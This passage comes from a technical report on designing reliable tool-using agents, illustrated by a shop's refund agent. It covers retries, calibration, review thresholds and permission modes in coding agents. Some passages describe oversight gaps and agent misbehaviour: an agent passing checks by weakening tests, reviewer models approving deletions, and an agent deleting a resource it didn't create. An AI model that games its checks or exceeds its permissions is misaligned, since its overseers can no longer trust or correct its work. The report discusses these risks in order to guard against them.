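Restarting after a crash carries a related risk, which Srinivasan calls replay divergence. A program that rebuilds its state by passing a log of past events to a model again may get a different result if the model or the prompt has changed since. After a crash, the refund program should read from its records that it has paid order 4417, rather than ask the model again what to do.

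### Staged changes and compensating actions

A staged change has no outside effect until the program commits it. *LEAP* (2026) uses staging to make agents faster. A draft model predicts several actions ahead, and the program runs the tools they call in a copy of the environment. The main model then generates its own action from each of the same contexts. The program keeps the predictions before the first mismatch and adopts the copy's state without running those tools again. A match shows that the main model would have chosen the same action, but that action may still be wrong.

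The shop can save an email as a draft and hold a refund as pending for an hour. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) stages information in a similar way. Whatever a model produces starts as a proposed value. It becomes validated once it passes checks on its format and source, and committed once it meets a further rule, which may require a person's agreement. If an earlier value changes, the system can invalidate the values that depend on it. If the shop did the same, a customer who withdrew her request during the hour would also cancel the pending refund.

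A completed payment can no longer be staged, so the program needs a compensating action, a second action that counteracts the first. A saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If the series can't continue, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Srinivasan lists the saga as one of six patterns for building agents.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
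|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Ask the recipient or the payment service to return the money | The money, if the recipient refuses |
| `send_email` | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |
| `close_ticket` | Reopen the ticket | An entry in the ticket's history |

After some failures, the program should retry the failed step instead of reversing the earlier ones. If the correct refund goes through but the email fails, the program should resend the email and leave the refund in place. Compensation is for a step that turns out to be wrong or makes no sense without the later ones. The compensating action is also a tool call, so it needs the same checks and its own key.

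### Limits on retries

Retrying a failed call helps only if the cause of the failure is likely to be temporary. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) first uses code to attempt recovery by fixed rules, and treats the failure as a problem with the whole plan only if no rule applies.

If each attempt independently fails 10% of the time, three attempts all fail only 0.1% of the time, so there is little reason to allow ten. If the payment service is down, the attempts aren't independent and all of them fail.

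Retry limits in different parts of a system multiply. If the model calls the program three times, the program calls the payment library three times for each of those calls, and the library makes three attempts per call, the service can receive 27 requests. It is safer to retry in one place. *Production Agent Architecture Methodology* lists what Srinivasan's patterns must specify in advance, including a deadline, a retry budget and a policy for partial results. For the refund, the developer might allow three attempts in two minutes with the same key, then mark the payment as uncertain and pass the case to a person.

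The agent can also repeat itself without any tool failing. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that in a common agent design nothing outside the model can reject its output, so an agent that makes no progress continues until it reaches an outside limit instead of reporting failure. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, argues that a fixed limit wastes effort on easy tasks and cuts off hard ones because it doesn't depend on whether the work is still improving. For drafting tasks, Shrivastava proposes stopping when new drafts no longer change in meaning and their measured quality stops rising. A simpler test for tool calls is whether the program has rejected the same call twice for the same reason, since a third attempt is then unlikely to help.

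Another reason to stop early is that failed attempts stay in the context and the agent starts to repeat their mistakes, according to *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026). The paper promotes its own framework, but this claim is consistent with the self-conditioning that other researchers measured in models without reasoning.

A limit on each run doesn't protect the shop if hundreds of runs fail in the same way, so developers also use a circuit breaker, which counts failures across all runs. After five refunds fail in a row, for example, it could block all refunds, alert a person, and later let one through as a test. A breaker that counts only failures would miss a faulty update that makes the agent refund the wrong people, because those payments succeed. To limit such losses, the shop can also cap the total it refunds in an hour.

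### Confidence scores and calibration

All these checks test whether a call breaks a rule. A confidence score instead estimates the probability that the call is right, so it might flag a mistake that breaks no rule, such as a refund for the wrong kettle.

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to the tokens in the call. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, report what they believe is the first evaluation of such scores for tool calls. Counting only the tokens that carry meaning made the score a better estimate of the probability that a call was right, but barely improved its ability to separate right calls from wrong ones. The score also depends on any reasoning the model wrote before the call, so a model that has wrongly concluded that order 4471 is the customer's will assign "4471" a probability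 close to 1.

Another way to score a call is to ask the model for it several times and count how many answers agree. Ye and colleagues found that this works better if the program groups calls by their parsed structure, so that a difference in spacing doesn't count as disagreement. As with repeated test runs, a few samples can all agree by chance. The developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes little compute, but the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text.

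A score is calibrated if it matches how often the calls are right. If a calibrated score gives 90% to each of 200 proposed refunds, about 180 of them should be correct. If only 150 are, the score is 15 points too high for that group. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of calls with similar confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of calls in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

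If half of all calls have 90% confidence and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

A calibrated score can still be useless for catching wrong calls. If 98% of the agent's refunds are correct and every refund gets a score of 98%, the calibration error is zero, but the score can't be used to tell which refunds are wrong.

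### The threshold for acting without review

Suppose a review by a person costs c, a wrong action costs L, and the proposed call is right with probability p. Without a review, the shop loses (1 − p)L on average. It should therefore skip the review only if

(1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

If a review costs £5 and a wrong refund costs £200 in money, staff time and lost goodwill, a review is worth its cost when confidence that the refund is correct is below 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%. The expected loss without a review is £4 at 98% confidence, which is less than the review costs, and £10 at 95%, which is more.

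The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers miss a share m of the wrong calls, the threshold becomes 1 − c/((1 − m)L). If they miss 20%, the threshold falls to 96.9% because review prevents fewer errors.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, derive a more general rule, with a value for each of the four possible outcomes:

threshold = (TN − FP) / ((TP − FN) + (TN − FP))

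TP is the value of executing a correct call, FP of executing a wrong call, TN of withholding a wrong call, and FN of withholding a correct call. If the shop sends every withheld call to a reviewer, TP is 0, FP is −£200, and TN and FN are both −£5. That gives 195/200, the same 97.5%.

### How well calibrated tool-calling models are

Subramani and colleagues tested three small Llama 3 models on 750 requests involving 50 tools. They compared the models' own token probabilities with MICE, a small classifier that estimates whether a call is right. MICE reads out a provisional answer from each of the model's internal layers and measures how similar each one is to the final call. The classifier, trained on 1,500 labelled examples, combines these similarities with the token probability to make its estimate.

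Each score then determined whether the call was executed. In the high-risk test, a right call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 9, and doing nothing scored 0, so a call was worth executing only if it had more than a 90% chance of being right.

| Model | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, best MICE version | Points per request, token probability | Points per request, best MICE version |
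|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 0.040 | −0.323 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 | 0.032 | −0.579 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 | 0.041 | −1.528 | 0.013 |

When they used token probabilities to decide whether to make a call, all three agents did worse than an agent that never called a tool. MICE was much better calibrated but gained little. The low-risk results imply that Llama 3 8B wrote the right call about 42% of the time, so a perfect confidence score would have earned about 0.42 points per request. MICE earned about 6% of that. Two simpler methods had nearly the same calibration error as MICE but earned no points.

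According to the paper, MICE can generalise to tools it has not been trained on, but in the high-risk test its best version scored slightly below zero on such tools for all three models. The shop's refund threshold is also stricter than the test's. In the test, the penalty for a wrong call was nine times the reward for a right one. For the shop, the ratio is 39, because an unreviewed error costs £195 more than a review and an unreviewed correct call saves £5. MICE also needs access to the model's internal layers, which a shop that rents its model through an API generally doesn't have.

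The confidence a model states is often less well calibrated than its probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for the confidence that four models stated. The error was 0.03 to 0.11 for their probabilities after recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed accuracy.

The type of tool seems to affect stated confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions that it got wrong in every set-up. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% in a version trained to search. On a set of maths problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% in a version trained to run code, which is still far too high for wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues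 suggest that search results are noisy but look like support, while running code gives definite feedback.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for correct answers and penalised wrong ones by the square of the stated confidence, so the penalty for a wrong answer was nine times as large at 90% confidence as at 30%. Calibration error fell by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. These results concern final answers, and the agents may have been better or worse at judging individual tool calls.

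*Last Step Matters* (2026) is closer to the shop's problem, because its agents stated their confidence with each tool call. Halfway through a run, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. The refund agent has to decide about the payment at its third call of five, so it would rely on a mid-run score.

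Recent models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material surrounded the evidence.

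A shop that trusted a stated confidence of 98% would skip the review. If the true figure were 82%, as in that test, the shop would lose an expected £36 per refund to save £5 on the review. Recalibration would lower the 98% to 82%, and the shop would then send every refund to a person. The score would be more accurate, but the shop would save nothing on reviews unless small differences between stated scores of 90% and 100% turned out to separate right calls from wrong ones.

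Few developers can apply the formula to a model's confidence in a single call, but they can more easily apply it to a type of call whose error rate they have measured. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2.5% of calls above the threshold are wrong, the shop would have to check 119 of them and find no errors, or about 190 and find one. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed models. Until it has checked the current model's calls, the shop can treat a low score as a reason to add a review, but it doesn't have enough evidence to skip one when the score is high.

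### Rules, a second model or a person

Rules in code cost almost nothing per call and always return the same result for the same input, but they can only test what the shop has recorded. In a pilot study, Afoud and Wu paired each coded check with an optional model that judged the same work. The coded checks produced eight of the nine corrections, at no extra cost per call. Nine corrections is a small sample, and it leaves out any errors that every check missed.

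A second model can read the customer's message and notice that she asked about a kettle. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studies such a verifier for customer-service agents, which approves or rejects each action in light of a plan. Its instructions require it to approve searches for a customer's identity and to reject changes to the database until the agent has confirmed that identity. They also warn against rejecting an identity search on the grounds that the identity is unconfirmed, which would leave the agent stuck. Code could apply both rules without that risk, because a program could record the type of action and whether the identity has been confirmed. A second model is more useful for questions that code can't answer.

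A verifier also misses errors and raises false alarms. The GPT-4o judge in the financial-report study missed about half of the errors in the final report. If the verifier and the agent share a weakness, such as trusting the note a customer typed at checkout, the verifier is likely to approve the resulting mistakes.

A human reviewer can phone the customer or ask for a photograph, but costs the most and may approve actions out of habit. AWS's *Predictable task execution* warns that reviewing every action creates a bottleneck. It recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility, so that some proceed automatically, some notify a person, and some wait for approval. It gives no figures for how often reviewers approve a wrong action.

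The following comparison uses made-up rates to show how the three checks combine. Out of 10,000 proposed refunds, 200 are wrong. Rules catch half of the wrong ones and reject no right ones. The second model catches 80% of the wrong refunds that reach it and rejects 5% of the right ones. A person reviews every rejection, at £5 each, and misses 10% of the errors. Each wrong refund costs £200. The comparison leaves out the small cost of the model calls.

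| Checks | Refunds a person reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | £40,000 |
| A person reviews everything | 10,000 | 20 | £54,000 |
| Rules | 100 | 110 | £22,500 |
| Second model | 650 | 56 | £14,450 |
| Rules, then second model | 670 | 38 | £10,950 |

Reviewing everything costs more than having no checks, because the average refund puts only £4 at risk. The second model does well only because a person reviews its rejections. Of the 650 refunds it rejects, 490 are correct, and without that review those customers would not get their money. The last row is probably too favourable, because errors that pass the rules may also be harder for the second model to catch. If a wrong refund cost more than about £2,600, reviewing everything would be the cheapest option in the table.

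The person also has to see what the program will do. *Harnessing Agent Skills* examined another agent system, Hermes, in which the preview of a full rewrite did not match the revision it then applied. To avoid this, the shop can build the approval screen from the stored call, fill in the customer's name, the item and the amount from its records, and cancel the approval if any of these changes before the payment.

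## Deciding which tool choices to leave to the model

Every constraint on the refund agent has a drawback. A fixed pipeline passes unplanned requests to staff, a shortlist can leave out the right tool, and a verifier rejects some correct refunds. But leaving the choice to the model leads to wrong refunds. The shop can weigh these drawbacks separately for each decision.

Developers more often ask whether a whole system should leave tool choices to the model. In Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows, where code sets the path in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own steps and tool use. They advise starting with the simplest design that works, and recommend workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

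Schluntz and Zhang give refund requests as an example of what a workflow can route to a separate process, but they also describe customer support as a natural fit for agents. These descriptions are compatible because a single refund involves some decisions that suit fixed code and others that suit a model. *Workflow vs. Agent* points out that many real systems combine workflows and agents.

### Four questions about each decision

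If a developer knows the right next call before the run starts, code should make that call. `close_ticket` always follows `send_email`, so asking a model to choose it only adds a chance of error. Mandl and colleagues begin their design guidelines similarly, suggesting that developers first ask whether ordinary rules are enough, or whether a model could write a program in advance that then runs without the model.

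The shop should next find out how varied its requests are, which it can do by sorting a few hundred old messages by the tool calls they needed. If customers describe a broken kettle in a thousand ways but all need the same five calls, a model should read the messages and code should choose the tools. If the messages needed forty different sequences, a pipeline that covered them all would be hard to maintain, and a model or a person would have to make more of the choices.

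The developer should also ask whether the result is easy to check. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting a model act alone mainly where checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. If checking is just as hard, a person has to use their own judgement, and the model serves as their assistant. Comparing the email address on an order with the customer's takes one line of code, but judging whether an apology will calm an angry customer may take a person as long as writing one.

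Finally, the developer has to ask whether the effect can be reversed, which depends on timing as well as on the tool. The shop can cancel a pending refund for free, but once the payment completes, it may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. Searches need no reversal, so the model can usually choose among them, as long as the program checks the result before using it to make a payment.

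Sometimes the developer can remove a risky choice by changing the tool. Anthropic found that its coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder, because those paths depend on the current folder. The developers changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without mistakes. Similarly, if `issue_refund` can only pay the card used for the order, the model can't send that order's refund to the wrong account.

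### The Deterministic Envelope

Mandl and colleagues combine these questions in a design they call the Deterministic Envelope. It lets a model work in any way until later steps would treat its result as settled, or until the result would have an effect that the process can't adequately control or undo. At that point, the process accepts the result only if it meets conditions fixed before the run.

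An envelope has four parts. It starts from an accepted state, such as the shop's current records. Inside the envelope, the model can call tools and revise its work in a different order each time, and everything it produces counts as a draft. An exit check then tests the draft, and only a draft that passes becomes the next accepted state. If y is the result, π(y) is the list of its properties that later steps depend on, and C is the set of conditions, then

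accept y if and only if π(y) meets C

Their example is a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. The seven conditions include passing the new and existing tests, adding no unapproved software library, and leaving the acceptance tests for the new requirement unchanged. One run writes the check directly and passes. A second uses an unapproved library and fails, even though its code may work. A third writes different code from the first and also passes, because the conditions concern what the code does rather than how it looks.

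The agent must not be able to change the conditions, or it could pass by weakening a test. The shop's refund agent can therefore read the returns policy but not edit it. Mandl and colleagues also want the agent to be free to stop and ask for a review, because forcing it to produce a result encourages it to guess.

The refund agent would need at least two envelopes. In the first, the model could search for orders, read the policy and question the customer in any order, and the program would check the proposed refund before paying it. The second would start after the payment is complete, and in it the model would draft the email. If the draft failed its check, the program would repeat only the second envelope, not the payment.

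How much the model may do before a check depends on how easily its actions can be checked and undone. The first two columns of options below come from Mandl and colleagues, and the shop examples were added for this report.

| Effect | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically. Example: assigning a ticket to the team that handles the product | Accept results, then review a sample or check them later. Example: labelling the cause of a complaint |
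| Irreversible | Give the model little freedom and check strictly before the effect. Example: refunding the price of one order | Require a person's approval, or don't use a model during the run. Example: paying compensation for a claimed injury |

The exit check covers only the properties that someone thought to include. In the IBAN example, the requirement doesn't mention lowercase letters, so one accepted program might allow them and another reject them. The shop's conditions could have a similar gap if they didn't specify what to pay when only the kettle's lid is broken. Two customers with that same complaint might then receive different refunds, one for the whole price and the other for a quarter of it. Both refunds would pass the check because neither breaks the conditions.

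Mandl and colleagues have not tested the design. They illustrate it with one invented software example and say that nobody has measured where the boundaries should go or whether the envelope improves on a less controlled process. They also have no general method for deriving the list of properties from a task's requirements, so the developer must still work out the list, which is the hardest part of the design.

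### Where coding agents place the check

A control point is a place in a run where code, a person or another model decides whether the next action may go ahead. Mandl and colleagues compare several coding products and find that some put their control points before individual actions and others put them after a long stretch of work.

| Product and setting | What the agent can do first | What requires a decision | Who decides |
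|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Read files | Most edits, commands and network access | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Routine edits in its working folder | Actions that may be destructive or go beyond the request | A second model, after any fixed rules |
| OpenAI Codex, Auto preset | Read, edit and run commands in its working folder | Editing files elsewhere or using the network | The user, or a reviewer agent if enabled |
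| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Change code on one separate branch | Merging the change into the main code | A person |

Such a comparison can quickly go out of date, as happened with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode used to be the built-in starting mode, but most sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Enterprise accounts and developers who pay through the API still start in manual mode.

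The change also affects deletions of critical folders, such as a user's home directory. Mandl and colleagues write that in Claude Code, users' rules cannot approve some of these deletions in advance. In auto mode, however, the second model can approve them without asking the user.

A model that reviews an agent's actions can also make mistakes. Mandl and colleagues leave open whether such a check can reliably limit variation, since the check itself may vary. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users can add fixed rules that Claude Code applies before the reviewing model sees an action, and Claude Code eventually asks the user if that model keeps blocking the agent's actions.

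According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox limits the files and network connections available to Codex, and a separate approval policy sets when it must stop for permission. Codex always requires approval before calling an outside tool labelled destructive. This protects users only if the tool's author labelled it correctly, so this rule could miss a payment tool that lacks the label.

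The Copilot agent works longer before a person has to decide whether to accept its changes. GitHub confines it to a single branch, a separate line of changes to the code, and restricts its internet access. The agent can't approve or merge its own work, and the person who requested a change can't approve the resulting pull request (the proposal to merge it). A late check is reasonable because a reviewer can reject the whole branch without affecting the main code. The shop can't discard a completed payment in the same way, so it has to check earlier.

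The comparison also covers Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which asks for confirmation before each tool call in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual users on 18 June 2026 and that Antigravity CLI would replace it. Companies with the relevant licences and users with paid API keys kept their access.

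### How much an error has to cost

The four-way table leaves out how much money an error costs. A clumsy sentence in an email is irreversible and hard to check, but it rarely justifies paying someone to approve every message. Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of controlling the choice in code can show when that control is worthwhile.

Suppose the shop compares two designs, using made-up figures. A fixed pipeline passes 10% of requests to staff, who charge £5 for each and make no mistakes, and it gets 0.2% of the rest wrong. An agent handles every request itself and gets 1% wrong. If h is the share of requests passed to staff, c the cost of each, e the error rates and L the loss from an error, the average costs per request are

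pipeline = h × c + (1 − h) × e(pipeline) × L = £0.50 + 0.0018L

agent = e(agent) × L = 0.01L

The two designs cost the same when

L = £0.50 / (0.01 − 0.0018) ≈ £61

The agent is cheaper than the pipeline only if an error costs less than £61. At the earlier figure of £200 for a wrong refund, 10,000 requests cost £8,600 with the pipeline and £20,000 with the agent. At £20 per error, they cost £5,360 with the pipeline and £2,000 with the agent.

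The break-even point moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| None | £61 |
| Pipeline passes 2% of requests to staff | £12 |
| Pipeline passes 30% to staff | £174 |
| Agent gets 2% wrong | £27 |
| Agent gets 0.5% wrong | £156 |
| Staff get 1% of their cases wrong | £69 |
| Pipeline gets 1% of the requests it handles wrong | £500 |

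In the last row, the pipeline is no more accurate than the agent on the requests it handles. Its only advantage is that staff handle the other 10% without mistakes, so the shop pays £5,000 per 10,000 requests to avoid ten errors.

The agent's average error rate can also mislead, because the requests that a pipeline can't handle are probably harder. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of the ordinary requests wrong, the same as the pipeline, and 8.2% of the unusual ones. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but all of its extra errors come from the unusual requests, and the pipeline is better only because it sends those requests to people. The developer therefore has to measure the agent on the requests that the pipeline would send to people.

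The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model and writing the pipeline, and it uses the same cost for every error. But the pipeline may mostly refuse refunds that the shop owes, while the agent may mostly pay refunds that the shop doesn't owe. In that case, the shop should give each kind of error its own cost.

### A mixed design for the refund agent

The shop doesn't have to choose between the two designs. It can let code handle the ordinary requests and give an agent some of those the pipeline would otherwise pass to staff:

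| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer wants | The model, with "other" and "unclear" among the options | Customers describe the same problem in many ways |
| Which order she means | Code, if her account has only one match. Otherwise, the model asks her | The shop's records or the customer can settle it |
| What else to look up | The model, using tools that only read data | The right search varies, and an unnecessary one costs little |
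| Whether to check the policy | Code, before every payment | The shop always needs the check |
| Whether to pay | Code, up to £100, and a person above that | A payment is hard to reverse |
| How to word the reply | The model, while code supplies the decision and the amount | Many wordings are suitable, but only one amount is correct |
| When to close the ticket | Code, after the email | The order never changes |

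Suppose the customer asks for a replacement kettle if it can arrive by Friday, and a refund if it can't. The fixed pipeline has no step for this request and passes it to staff. In the mixed design, the model can look up stock and delivery dates. If the next kettle would arrive on Monday, the model proposes a refund, and code runs the policy and payment checks. If a kettle can arrive by Friday, the model passes the case to a person with the delivery date, because the agent has no tool for sending replacements.

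The agent's accuracy matters only on the requests it takes over. Suppose it resolves 600 of the 1,000 unusual requests in every 10,000, and staff handle the other 400. If it gets 1% of the 600 wrong, it adds six errors at £200 each, and the total cost falls from £8,600 to £6,800. If it gets 8.2% wrong, it adds about 49 errors, and the total rises to about £15,440. The mixed design saves money only if the agent's error rate on these requests is below 2.5%, which is also the confidence threshold's limit for skipping a £5 review.

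The shop can test the agent without risking money by having it propose an answer to each unusual request while staff still decide. Once the shop has compared enough of the agent's answers with the staff's decisions, it can let the agent handle the types of request it gets right and keep sending the rest to staff.

### The case for leaving more to the model

A fixed pipeline works well for requests that its developers foresaw, but new kinds of request keep arriving. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where a developer can't write out the steps in advance, and some of the 2026 evidence supports this. Malik's system for network faults still used an agent for about a quarter of its cases after eight months, and the disaster investigations in Cui and colleagues' study also relied on one. But neither study compared an agent with a pipeline on the same open-ended work, so neither shows that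 the agent did better.

Agents can also change their approach when something fails. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, presents this ability to recover as one of their main advantages over predefined code paths. It may explain why model control more often passed every test in the COBOL comparison, where the model learned from each failed test that its program was wrong. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, however, agents rarely acted on evidence that was merely present in their input. An agent may therefore recover better if code checks its work and reports failures clearly. For example, the refund agent would benefit from an error stating that the order belongs to another customer, rather than a record in which the model has to notice a different name.

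Rules also need upkeep. A change to the returns policy, a new product line or a new format in the order system can break a pipeline. Suppose upkeep costs the shop £2,000 a month. In the first cost example, the pipeline saves £1.14 per request when an error costs £200, so the shop needs about 1,750 requests a month to cover the upkeep. A shop with 300 requests a month would do better to have staff handle all of them, at a cost of £1,500, than to maintain the pipeline. An agent needs upkeep too, since the shop has to retest it after every change of model, prompt or tool.

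The broadest argument for leaving choices to the model is that better models will make today's constraints obsolete. Qi and colleagues reject this argument because a model that samples its decisions can never guarantee a required step. But the shop may not need a guarantee for every decision. If each error costs £200, the agent becomes cheaper than the pipeline once it gets fewer than 0.43% of requests wrong. Below 0.18%, the agent makes fewer errors than the pipeline and needs no staff, so it is cheaper whatever an error costs.

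Some constraints already make little difference for certain models. In Zhang and colleagues' airline test, for example, one model rarely attempted forbidden actions. Anthropic offers auto mode only with newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but doesn't say in its documentation whether this is because they make fewer dangerous choices. It has also relaxed some of auto mode's limits. Earlier versions blocked every direct push, or upload, to a project's default branch, but auto mode now generally allows such pushes.

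Over the same period, however, Anthropic added far more limits than it removed. At least seven releases added kinds of action that the second model blocks by default, such as printing live passwords or deleting by wildcard in shared temporary folders. One addition covers deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which closely matches what happened at PocketOS. The new rules don't show that the models became more dangerous, since people may have given them more access or discovered more ways for them to fail. But as people have reviewed fewer actions by hand in this product, the list of things the agent may not do on its own has grown.

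A model may also perform better on average without being more reliable. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% time horizon on METR's original tasks rose almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models they tested were not reliably more consistent than older ones. The results come from particular models and tasks, and later models may do better, but these findings are a reason to measure reliability directly.

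How long a constraint remains useful probably depends on why the developer added it. A short catalogue helps a model that confuses similar tools, and a fixed order of steps helps one that loses track of its plan. Both may become unnecessary as models improve. A unique key on each payment remains useful because even the best model can't always tell a slow request from a lost one. A limit on the agent's authority remains useful as long as the shop wants a person to approve large payments.

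Whenever the shop changes models, it can test the first kind of constraint by removing it in a copy of the system, replaying old requests with simulated payments, and comparing the errors. The agent becomes cheaper than the pipeline when its error rate falls below 0.43%. To be 95% sure that the rate is that low, the shop would have to check about 700 representative runs and find no errors.
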